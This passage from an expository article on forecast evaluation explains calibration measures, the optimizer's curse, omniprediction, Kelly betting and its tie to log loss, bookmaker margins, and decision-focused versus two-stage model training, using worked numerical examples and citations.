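When the errors are spread over many different forecasts, ECE overstates the harm to every user. For example, a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are all 2 percentage points too high has an ECE of 0.02. A user with one threshold chooses the wrong action only when the forecast and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of it. This happens about 2% of the time, and only when her actions have nearly the same expected payoff. The umbrella user loses about 0.0004 a day, and no other user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more.

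Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibrating the forecasts. They prove that this loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.02, the worst-off user could therefore lose as little as 0.0004 or as much as 0.04.

Both quantities are also hard to measure. If no two forecasts in a record are equal, each group contains a single case, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly miscalibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues show that true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 produce an apparent decision loss of at least 1/9, however long the record. They suggest that users round the forecasts before acting on them. With a thousand forecasts, rounding down to multiples of about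 0.1 keeps the groups from being too coarse or too small, and the user's swap regret is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. They also construct a measure with soft-edged groups that converges faster.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker calibration requirement that doesn't change how users act on forecasts. Its Cutoff Calibration Error measures how closely forecasts match outcomes, on average, over intervals such as all forecasts between 20% and 50%. Analysts can estimate this error from data, but a low value guarantees only that users could gain little by relabelling the forecasts without changing their order.

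### Three measures and the users they protect

A forecaster can have a better log loss than a constant forecast of the base rate and still leave his followers worse off than if they had ignored him. *U-Calibration* gives an example for the Brier score with forecasts of 0% and 100%, and it also works for log loss if the forecasts are slightly less extreme. Suppose an event happens half the time. A forecaster says 95% or 5% equally often, and his forecast is on the correct side of 50% in 80% of cases. His log loss is 0.640, against 0.693 for a constant 50%.

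The user has to bet on or against the event each time. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so she should bet on the event whenever its probability is above 10%. With the constant forecast she always bets on it and makes 0.40 on average. With the forecaster's forecasts she makes 0.30 on average, because she bets against the event whenever he says 5%, even though the event happens 20% of the time in those cases.

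The U-calibration error is the most that any user with bounded payoffs loses by acting on the forecasts instead of on the best constant forecast. Over $T$ forecasts, a forecaster can make it shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, which is as fast as if he had known the user's payoffs in advance. But even zero error is a modest guarantee. Hu and Wu note that a forecaster who says 25% before every dry day and 75% before every wet one has no U-calibration error, since nobody would do better with a constant 50%. Someone who protects against rain whenever the forecast is above 20% would still protect every day, although she could protect on only the wet days if she read 25% as dry and 75% as wet.

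The calibration decision loss covers the same users but compares their payoffs with what they would have earned using the recalibrated forecasts, so it does count this failure. Hu and Wu give a method that reduces this loss almost as fast, in proportion to $T^{-1/2}\log T$, a rate that no method can achieve for ECE.

A third family of measures is popular in machine learning because tiny changes to the forecasts barely affect them. One is the distance to calibration, the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Another, the smooth calibration error, is always between half this distance and the full distance. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that forecasts can do well on these measures and still lead to bad decisions. In its example, the forecast is 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains,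 and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day, even though the forecasts are only 0.01 percentage points from a calibrated 50% and their log loss is 0.6933, compared with 0.6931 for forecasting 50% every day.

Hartline and colleagues remedy this by adding random noise to each forecast. In this example, noise of up to 1 percentage point either way makes the forecasts for wet and dry days almost indistinguishable, and the umbrella user is right on 49.5% of days instead of none. In general, if the distance to calibration is $\varepsilon$, suitable noise limits the decision loss to a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other correction to the forecasts can guarantee a better rate.

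The table gives the rates for a forecaster whose opponent chooses the outcomes. Ignoring constants, an error after ten thousand forecasts is about 0.01 at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ and 0.046 at $T^{-1/3}$.

| Measure | What it bounds for any user with bounded payoffs | How fast a forecaster can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Loss compared with the best constant forecast | $T^{-1/2}$ |
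| Calibration decision loss | Loss compared with recalibrated forecasts | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |
| ECE | Half the largest possible loss from miscalibration | Slightly faster than $T^{-1/3}$, but no faster than $T^{-0.456}$ |
| Distance to calibration | Nothing directly; after adding noise, its square root limits the loss | At least $T^{-1/2}$, but no faster than $T^{-2/3}$ |

### Calibration for each action

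A user with a few possible actions needs forecasts to be right only on average within each group that leads her to the same action. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days when a forecaster says 60%, and on 60% of an equal number of days when he says 80%. Someone who finds an umbrella worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50% carries one on all of these days. The average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 70%, so she acts correctly and gets the payoff she expected. Someone with a threshold of 70% makes the wrong choice every day, because she carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% and leaves it at home when it is 80%.

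Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts decision calibrated for a set of users if predicted probabilities match outcome frequencies on average among the cases where a user's optimal decision rule picks a given action. This must hold for every user's rule and every action. The users then get accurate estimates of their losses, and none of them would do better by using another's decision rule.

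This matters most when there are many possible outcomes. Full calibration requires the outcome frequencies to match every distinct list of probabilities the forecaster might announce, and the data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. A common shortcut is to calibrate only the probability of the most likely outcome. Zhao and colleagues show that this protects someone whose only options are to name an outcome or say "I don't know", but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) notes that such shortcuts don't extend to decisions in general. For users with at most $K$ actions, the data needed for decision calibration grow only polynomially with $K$ and the number of outcomes.

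Zhao and colleagues' method searches for the decision rule whose groups show the largest average mismatch between forecasts and outcomes, shifts the forecasts in each group to remove it, and repeats. They tested it on a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions into seven categories. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the losses calculated from the network's probabilities, but the two almost matched after recalibration. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each, recalibration narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses but reduced the actual losses only slightly, so most of the benefit was in predicting losses more accurately. The method also narrowed the gap on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, though by less when there were 1,000 categories.

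The guarantee weakens as users have more actions to choose from. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves an upper bound on swap regret that is proportional to both the remaining calibration error and the number of actions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* shows that decision calibration is also computationally hard, even with two actions. The version that Zhao and colleagues ran replaces the exact search with an approximate one.

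### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are right on average can still be too high for the option someone chooses. Suppose two options are both worth 0, and a decision maker estimates each with independent normal noise of variance 1. Neither estimate is biased. She chooses the higher of the two estimates $X_1$ and $X_2$, which equals

$$\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}+\frac{|X_1-X_2|}{2}.$$

The first term averages 0 and the second averages $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.56. The chosen option therefore looks worth 0.56 on average but is actually worth 0 on average. With ten such options, the best-looking one would look worth 1.54 on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive.

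Calibrating each option's forecasts separately does not guarantee that the forecast for the chosen option is calibrated. For example, a manager might choose between two projects that both succeed if demand rises and both fail if it doesn't, with the two outcomes equally likely. A different analyst assesses each project and gives it either an 80% or a 20% chance of success. Each analyst is perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent. The manager picks the project with the higher forecast. In the 32% of cases where the analysts disagree, the chosen project has a forecast of 80% but succeeds only half the time. Over all cases, the manager expects a success rate of 59.6% and gets 50%.

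A full Bayesian posterior avoids the curse. The posterior mean is the average value of an option given all the evidence, including the estimates for its rivals, so learning which option ranked highest doesn't change it. If the analysts disagree, the posterior probability of success is 50% for both projects. For noisy estimates of value, the posterior mean pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. Suppose the true values vary across options with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The higher of two estimates then averages 0.80. The posterior mean is half of each estimate, so the decision maker expects 0.40 on average from the chosen option, which matches its average true value.

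Halving every estimate doesn't change which option ranks highest, but adjusting for unequal noise can. With the same prior, an estimate of 2.0 with noise variance 9 has a posterior mean of 0.20, while an estimate of 1.5 with noise variance 1 has a posterior mean of 0.75.

This solution works only if the prior and noise model are right and the posterior uses everything that influenced the choice. Even then, it works only on average over problems drawn from the prior. If every option is worth 0 but the prior allows for variation, the decision maker will still be disappointed. Decision calibration instead uses data to address the problem, by comparing predictions with outcomes only in the cases where the user took the action.

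### One forecast for many users

A company that sells medical predictions may have customers whose treatments and costs differ, and a hospital's own costs change over time. Retraining a model for each hospital would be expensive, and the company may never learn what the costs are. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines a forecaster that could serve all the hospitals. For every loss function in some set, a user who uses the forecast to choose her best action does at least as well, within a small margin, as she would with whichever rule in a comparison class is best for that loss function. The true probabilities always satisfy this definition.

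The comparison class can include rules that use information the forecast might have missed, such as "protect whenever the sky is clear", so omniprediction can require resolution as well as calibration. The constant 50% forecaster fails if the class contains a useful rule of this kind. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the original construction, which used multicalibration. This requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) instead combines decision calibration with a similar condition that accounts for the actions prescribed by a class of benchmark rules, which limits swap regret against those rules.

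Isotonic regression is a more modest version already in common use. It recalibrates forecasts by fitting the best relabelling that keeps their order. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper score, this single correction does about as well as the best order-preserving relabelling chosen for that score.

Foster and Hart ask how a new forecaster can absorb everything useful in an existing one. A simple method is to announce how often the event happened on past occasions when the existing forecaster said what she says today. This works for the Brier score and other scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail users who change their action at a sharp threshold. If dry and wet days alternate and the existing forecaster always says the same thing, the running frequency of rain is 50% before every dry day and slightly less before every wet one. Someone who carries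 an umbrella at 50% or above is wrong every day. Foster and Hart's stronger method calibrates the new forecasts within every combination of old and new forecast. Users with bounded payoffs then have no regret in the long run and can ignore the old forecaster. The proof does not cover log loss, which has no upper limit.

For yes-or-no events, serving every user need not take much more data than serving one known user. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), the error of the best methods shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases, which matches the optimal rate for a single loss function apart from logarithmic factors. With more outcomes, the known methods need far more data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites a method for a broad set of losses that needs about $\varepsilon^{-(K+1)}$ cases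 to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with $K$ outcomes. At that rate, halving the error with ten outcomes would take about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the best yes-or-no methods.

A general-purpose forecaster also has to distinguish more cases than any one user needs. The orchard owner needs to know only whether a night will be mild, and her neighbour only whether it will be freezing, so either of them needs just two different forecasts. Serving both takes three, because nights that are neither mild nor freezing need their own forecast. If a model can give only two different forecasts, one tuned to the owner's decision will be more useful to her than one designed to score well for everybody.

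## Theory: Kelly betting and the log score

For most users, log loss averages over many decisions they will never face, but it directly determines the returns of a gambler who bets repeatedly at fair odds, reinvests everything and sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible. Each bet changes the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by the market's log loss minus the gambler's own.

### A gambler with a private wire

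Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. Suppose the wire is right 80% of the time. The gambler maximizes his expected wealth by betting everything on every game, and it grows by 60% with each bet. But he loses everything the first time the wire is wrong, and his chance of surviving ten bets is 11%.

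Kelly asked what fixed fraction $f$ of his wealth the gambler should bet if he plans to keep playing. A win multiplies his wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so in the long run the logarithm of his wealth grows on each bet by an average of

$$0.8\ln(1+f)+0.2\ln(1-f).$$

The growth rate is largest when $f$ is 0.6, where it is 0.193, or about 21% a bet. Kelly showed that, with probability one, a gambler who bets this fraction eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who bets a different fraction.

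The 20%-or-80% rain forecaster in the first section also beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.193 in log loss. If someone used her forecasts to bet on rain at even odds, with Kelly's stakes, the natural log of their wealth would grow by the same 0.193 per bet on average.

### Why growth equals a difference in log loss

Suppose that for each possible outcome $k$, someone sells a contract for $m_k$ dollars that pays 1 dollar if that outcome happens. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) calls prices fair when they add up to 1. Fair prices can still differ from the true probabilities. As before, $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the forecast, here the bettor's.

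At fair prices a bettor can spend all her wealth on contracts without taking any risk, because buying the same number of each returns exactly what she paid. Her only decision is what share $a_k$ of her wealth to spend on each outcome. If outcome $y$ happens, her wealth is multiplied by $a_y/m_y$. By her own lights, she expects the logarithm of her wealth to grow by

$$\sum_k q_k\ln a_k-\sum_k q_k\ln m_k.$$

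She cannot change the second sum. The first is the negative of her expected log loss if she announced $a$ as her forecast. Since log loss is a proper score, her best choice is $a=q$, which means dividing her money among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, whatever the prices are, as Kelly noted.

If outcome $y$ happens, the logarithm of her wealth therefore changes by

$$\ln\frac{q_y}{m_y}=(-\ln m_y)-(-\ln q_y),$$

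the market's log loss minus her own. Averaging over the true probabilities gives the growth rate

$$D(p,m)-D(p,q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so $D(p,m)$ is the market's excess log loss and $D(p,q)$ is hers. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a betting test for AI agents, state the rule in this form. The bettor's wealth grows if her probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by log loss.

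Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) show in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that after any series of bets, a Kelly bettor's wealth is her starting wealth multiplied by $e^{L_m - L_b}$, where $L_m$ is the market's total log loss and $L_b$ is hers. This holds whether or not she knows the true probabilities.

When there are only two outcomes, money spent on both sides partly cancels out. The bettor gets the same result by betting on one side and keeping the rest as cash. If her forecast $q$ is above the price $m$, she bets on the event with a fraction

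$$f=\frac{q-m}{1-m}$$

of her wealth. If her forecast is below the price, she bets the fraction $(m-q)/m$ against the event.

Kelly bettors can also set the price themselves by betting with one another. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price then settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, gives an example in which two forecasters, Bob and Alice, have $50 each. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance of winning and Alice gives it 50%, so they trade at 65 cents, and Bob stakes $21.43. If the home team wins, Bob has $61.54 and Alice has $38.46. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give Bob a probability of 61.54%.

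### A winning bet with a losing stake

A bettor can be right about which side to bet on and still lose most of her wealth. Suppose an event has a true probability of 55%, the market offers even odds, and the bettor believes the probability is 65%. The Kelly formula gives a stake of $0.15/0.50$, or 30% of her wealth. Her growth rate is

$$0.55\ln 1.3+0.45\ln 0.7=-0.016.$$

Her log loss is 0.709 and the market's is 0.693, so the growth identity gives the same answer. If she had staked half as much, her growth rate would have been 0.004. Using the true probability, she would have staked 10% of her bankroll, which would have grown at a rate of 0.005.

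The next table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 such bets.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Growth rate per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.005 | $1,650 | $2,705 |
| 15% | +0.004 | $1,453 | $4,432 |
| 30% | −0.016 | $198 | $19,219 |

The 30% stake has by far the highest average because a few very lucky bettors become extremely rich, but the median bettor loses four fifths of her money.

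With flat stakes, she would earn an average of 10% of the amount staked, or $100 over the 100 bets at $10 each. A flat bettor has one decision threshold, the market price, so any forecast above 50% would have led her to the same bet. A Kelly bettor also uses the forecast to decide how much to stake, so an exaggerated forecast costs her money even when it is on the correct side of the price.

Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give a convenient approximation for bets at even odds on events with probabilities near 50%. If the true probability is $0.5+\delta$ and the bettor's estimate is too high by $\xi$, her growth rate is about

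$$2(\delta^2-\xi^2).$$

In the example $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\xi$ is 0.10, which gives −0.015. She needs an error smaller than her true edge.

They also consider a bettor whose errors vary from bet to bet, normally distributed with mean zero, and who doesn't bet when she sees no edge. When the standard deviation of her errors equals the true edge, their formula gives about a quarter of the growth she would have with perfect knowledge. Growth turns negative when the standard deviation exceeds about 1.2 times the edge.

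### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many professional gamblers bet only a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly stake, which they call fractional Kelly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly stake on a more moderate belief:

$$\lambda\,\frac{q-m}{1-m}=\frac{q'-m}{1-m},\qquad\text{where}\qquad q'=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)m.$$

The new belief $q'$ is a blend of the bettor's forecast and the market price. In the example, a bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount is betting as if the probability were 57.5%, which is much closer to the true 55% than the original forecast. The growth identity applies to the blend, whose log loss of 0.689 is lower than both the market's and the bettor's.

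Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a Bayesian reason for blending. Suppose the bettor's belief rests on $t$ past trials of the same event, and she thinks the market price reflects $t'$ other trials. Under a standard model for learning a frequency, she should combine her belief and the price with $\lambda=t/(t+t')$. If she thinks the price reflects three times as much evidence as she has, she should bet a quarter of the Kelly stake.

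Baker and McHale (2013) argue in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* that bettors should shrink their stakes because the Kelly formula treats an estimated probability as if it were exact. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *never go full kelly* objects that the probability used by a Bayesian with logarithmic utility already accounts for her uncertainty. The objection is correct for a single bet because expected log growth is linear in the true probability, so it depends only on the average of the probabilities she considers possible, not on their spread.

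The two positions are compatible, because the objection assumes that the 65% is what the bettor believes after considering everything, including the market price. An estimate from a statistical model usually doesn't account for the price. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, since she bets most on the events where her estimate is furthest from the price, and these are often the events where her error is largest.

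A bettor with a true edge can always make her wealth grow by betting a small enough fraction of it. For a tiny stake, the growth rate nearly equals the expected profit, because the penalty for volatility depends on the square of the stake. If she has no edge, reducing the stake won't create one.

### A calibrated forecaster who loses money

Suppose half of all events have a 30% chance and half have a 70% chance. The market correctly prices contracts on them at 30 and 70 cents. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds apart always says 50%, so he is perfectly calibrated, like the base-rate rain forecaster.

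He sees an edge of 20 percentage points on every bet. When the price is 30 cents he buys, thinking that the contract is worth 50 cents, and when it is 70 cents he bets against the event for the same reason. Each time he stakes 29% of his wealth and expects a growth rate of 0.087. But the prices are right, so he has no edge and only breaks even on average. His actual growth rate is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.7\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}=-0.082,$$

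a loss of about 8% of his wealth per bet. After 50 bets, a median bettor who started with $1,000 has $16. Staking half as much would still shrink his wealth by about 2% a bet, and the only fraction that avoids a loss is zero.

*Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves a similar result for investment portfolios. Under the true probabilities, a portfolio's expected log wealth falls short of the best possible by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the belief under which that portfolio would be optimal. An investor with that belief expects the portfolio to beat the truly best one by the same divergence in the opposite direction. The best choice for the 50% forecaster is not to bet, so the shortfall is his expected loss of 0.082 in log wealth, while he wrongly expects a gain of 0.087.

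The guarantee that calibrated forecasts leave no swap regret does not apply to him, because it requires each action to have the same payoffs every time. If every contract cost 30 cents, he would be right to buy them all, since half of them would pay $1. Here the price changes with the true probability, so he faces two different decisions, and his forecast is wrong for both.

He would avoid this loss if he were calibrated separately at each market price. When the market price is 30 cents and he forecasts 50%, the event happens 30% of the time, so recalibrating would change his forecast to 30% and he would stop betting. The problem is already visible in his log loss, which is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the market. The difference is his rate of loss.

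### The bookmaker's margin

Real bookmakers set prices that add up to more than 1. The excess, called the margin or overround, can leave a forecaster who is more accurate than the bookmaker with nothing worth betting on. If a bookmaker considers a match's two possible results equally likely and applies a 5.3% margin, which Grady and colleagues report for their football odds, a contract that pays $1 on either result costs 52.65 cents. A forecaster who knows that the true probability of one result is 52% would, on average, have a lower log loss than the bookmaker's 50% forecast but lose money by betting on either side.

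Any forecast between 47.35% and 52.65% leads to no bet. Improving a forecast within this range lowers log loss without changing profit, so past profits can be a poor guide to who has the best probabilities, even for someone who only wants to make money. In *Economic Darwinism*, Johnstone (2007) simulated gamblers betting against a bookmaker and found that log loss and the Brier score were generally more likely than trading profits to rank rival forecasters correctly.

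Even when a bet is still worth making, the margin can remove most of the growth. In an example from *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026), a bettor gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the prices are 45, 35 and 30 cents. Only the first is worth buying, and the Kelly stake is 9% of her wealth. If her probabilities are correct, her wealth grows at a rate of 0.005 per bet. If the same prices were scaled down to add up to 1, the rate would be 0.021, so the 10% margin reduces her growth rate by about three quarters.

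With a margin, the bettor has to take the odds into account. Kelly worked out the best stakes for this case and found that they sometimes include a bet with a negative expected profit. Suppose the prices in the last example were 35, 31 and 40 cents instead. The bettor would stake 29% of her wealth on the first outcome and 12% on the second, even though the second contract costs 31 cents and has an expected payout of 30 cents. She buys it because it pays only if the first bet loses, so it partly insures her against that loss.

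In horse racing the margin is larger still, and the market is often better informed. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 AI models on Japanese races where the track keeps about 20% of the money bet. All 29 lost money on average against the closing odds, which had a better log score than any of the models.

### Turning a better score into a profit

Other staking rules link profit to other scores. Aldous and Bruss describe two friends who disagree about the probability of an event and trade contracts on it. The price is the midpoint of their two probabilities, and the number of contracts is proportional to the difference between them. Each friend's expected profit is then a constant times the difference between their expected Brier scores, so the friend with the better expected Brier score profits on average.

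Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, generalize this to every proper score and any market. For the Brier score, the bettor buys $2(q_k-m_k)$ contracts on each outcome $k$, and for log loss she buys $\ln q_k-\ln m_k$. A negative number means betting against the outcome. Her expected profit in dollars is then

$$\underbrace{\text{market's expected loss}-\text{her expected loss}}_{\text{score gap}}+\underbrace{D(m,q)}_{\text{divergence from the market}}-\underbrace{\text{liquidity loss}}_{\text{price impact}},$$

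where "loss" in the first term means the score. The divergence measures how far her forecast is from the market price. For log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the price to the forecast, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance between them. The liquidity loss is the extra she pays because her own buying pushes the price up.

For log loss the proof takes one line. If outcome $y$ happens and there is no price impact, her profit is what she receives minus what she paid:

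$$\ln\frac{q_y}{m_y}-\sum_k m_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}=\ln\frac{q_y}{m_y}+D(m,q).$$

The first term on the right is the market's log loss minus hers.

The divergence is never negative, so if it is at least as large as the liquidity loss, she makes an expected profit whenever she beats the market on the score that determines her stakes. Because of the divergence, she can also profit with a worse score than the market. If the market price is exactly right, the divergence cancels her score deficit and she breaks even before costs, however bad her forecast is. The calibrated forecaster who always says 50% would therefore lose nothing on average with these stakes, although full Kelly betting ruins him.

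Gu and colleagues introduce the theorem with three examples in which greater accuracy does not seem to bring greater profit. The table adds a comparison by log loss.

| | Kelly example | Largest-gap example | Inaccurate winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64%, 32%, 4% | 61%, 39%, 0% | 90%, 10% |
| Market price | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 89%, 1% | 50%, 50% |
| True probabilities | 10%, 10%, 80% | 5%, 10%, 85% | 60%, 40% |
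| Better Brier score | Forecaster | Forecaster | Market |
| Better log loss | Market | Market | Market |
| Bet | Full Kelly | First outcome only | First outcome only |
| Expected profit on the amount staked | −28% | −50% | +20% |

In the first example, the forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but loses money with Kelly stakes. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly treating the forecast as the truth, but log loss predicts it exactly. The forecaster gives the most likely outcome 4%, while the market gives it 10%, so his log loss is 2.73 against the market's 2.09. His growth rate is the market's log loss minus his, or −0.64. The Brier-based stakes would earn him an expected 0.14 dollars, of which 0.06 comes from the score gap and 0.08 from the divergence. Stakes based on log loss would lose him 0.49. He therefore needs to know which score he beats the market on before he chooses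 his stakes.

At fair prices, a forecaster who beats the market on expected log loss has a positive expected profit with full Kelly stakes. Her expected log growth is positive, and her expected final wealth is at least her starting wealth times $e$ raised to that growth. This is consistent with another theorem of Gu and colleagues that, for each score, only one staking rule guarantees a profit whenever the forecaster has the better score. They treat two rules as the same if they agree closely when the forecast is near the price, ignoring scale and equal purchases of every contract. Kelly buys $q_k/m_k$ contracts for each dollar of wealth, which for small disagreements is almost exactly one more than the log score's rule, $\ln q_k-\ln m_k$.

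In the second example, the forecaster bets only on the outcome where his forecast and the price differ most. He gives zero probability to an outcome with an 85% chance, so his log loss is infinite, and full Kelly would probably bankrupt him on the first bet. In the third, the forecast is far too high but on the correct side of the price, so a flat bet is profitable. Full Kelly would stake 80% of the bettor's wealth, giving a growth rate of −0.29. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, used a simulation and data from three sports and found that forecasts can be profitable without superior accuracy, both systematically and by luck.

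For a single yes-or-no event, any bettor with a better expected score than the market is on the correct side of the price and can profit with any small stake. Over many events, profit also depends on how the bettor sizes her stakes. Suppose the price is always 50 cents. In one event out of ten, the true probability is 60% and she forecasts 60%. In the other nine, it is 52% and she forecasts 49.9%. Her forecasts beat the market on both log loss and the Brier score. If she buys one contract each time, she gains 10 cents on average on the first event but loses 2 cents on each of the other nine, for a total loss of 8 cents. If her stakes are proportional to her disagreement with the market, she bets 100 times as much on the first event as on each of the others and makes a profit.

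### What the equivalence requires

Kelly growth equals a difference in log loss only for someone who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He conceded that in a game with a fixed end, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. In a 1979 paper quoted in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, the economist Paul Samuelson granted that the log maximizer would almost certainly end up richer over enough bets, but argued that this was no reason to abandon his own tastes for risk.

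*Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score* shows that, among all the probabilities a statistical model could produce, those that minimize log loss on past data would have earned the most on that data for an investor with logarithmic utility. Investors who are more or less averse to risk may be better served by other forecasts, because these probabilities can be too bold or too cautious for them.

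The bettor must also reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected profit. On the even-odds bet with a true probability of 55%, he makes the same bet whether he believes the probability is 56% or 95%, although the two forecasts have very different log losses.

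The odds must be fair, because a margin creates a range of forecasts that lead to no bet. The bettor must also be able to trade as much as she wants without moving the price. According to *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, when forecasters place Kelly bets against one another and their own bets set the odds, the resulting score is no longer proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by exaggerating or moderating her belief. But near honesty is still an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

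Price impact makes log loss the payoff in some markets run by an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone and raises a contract's price by a formula as people buy it. Robin Hanson designed versions based on proper scores. Gu and colleagues show that in these markets the liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence, leaving only the score gap. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from $m$ to her forecast $q$ makes a profit proportional to the log loss of the old price minus that of her forecast. She receives this in dollars on a single trade, so she needs neither logarithmic utility nor reinvestment. The largest prediction markets, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, instead match buyers with sellers, so a trader's price impact there depends on what other people have offered.

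## Computational experiments: training on prediction error or on decision cost

The theorems so far compare existing forecasts. A developer who knows which decision a model will serve can train it on the cost of that decision instead of on log loss or squared error. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training in theory, in simulations and in a randomized trial. Which one leads to better decisions depends mainly on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data.

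### Two ways to train the same model

Suppose a driver has to choose a route. Let $c$ be the list of each road's cost and $w$ a list that marks which roads a route uses, so the route's total cost is $c^\top w$. The driver doesn't know $c$ in advance but can observe features $x$, such as the weather.

In two-stage training, a developer first fits a model $h$ to past features and costs by minimizing a prediction error. For a new case, the model predicts $\hat c=h(x)$, and an optimization program finds the route $w^*(\hat c)$ that would have the lowest cost if the prediction were correct. The fitting does not take the choice of route into account.

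Decision-focused learning runs the whole sequence during training. For each past case, the model predicts the costs, the program chooses a route, and the developer works out what that route would really have cost. She then adjusts the model to bring this cost down. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined the decision loss for one case as

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c),$$

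the true cost of the chosen route minus the cost of the cheapest route in hindsight. On average it exceeds regret by an amount that doesn't depend on the predictions, so minimizing either one minimizes the other.

Since the total cost is linear in $c$, the best route depends only on the average road costs given the features. Squared error is lowest when the model predicts those averages, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, two-stage training would also find the best routes.

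*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that when a model isn't flexible enough, a better fit can lead to worse decisions. In its example, one route always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$. A least-squares line fits the data much better than a rival line but puts the point for switching routes at $x=4$. The true switching point is near $x=1$, where the rival line puts it. Drivers who rely on the better-fitting line therefore take the wrong route whenever $x$ is between about 1 and 4.

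As a simplified example, suppose $x$ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The fixed route costs 3, and the variable route costs 10 when $x$ is 0 and 2 otherwise.

| $x$ | Cost of variable route | Least-squares line | Decision-focused line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | −5.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | −9.5 |
| Mean squared error | | 5.1 | 42.7 |
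| Average regret | | 0.4 | 0 |

No straight line fits these costs, so a linear model is misspecified. The least-squares line is a compromise between one high-cost condition and four low-cost ones. It is above 3 when $x$ is 1 or 2, so the driver takes the fixed route at a cost 1 higher than necessary. The decision-focused line is above 3 only when $x$ is 0, so every decision is right. However, it makes absurd predictions, including negative costs, and its squared error is about four times that of always predicting the average cost.

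Those predictions suit only this driver. If the fixed route cost 1, the variable route would never be worth taking, but a driver following the least-squares line would take it in one case out of five, and a driver following the decision-focused line would take it in three out of five.

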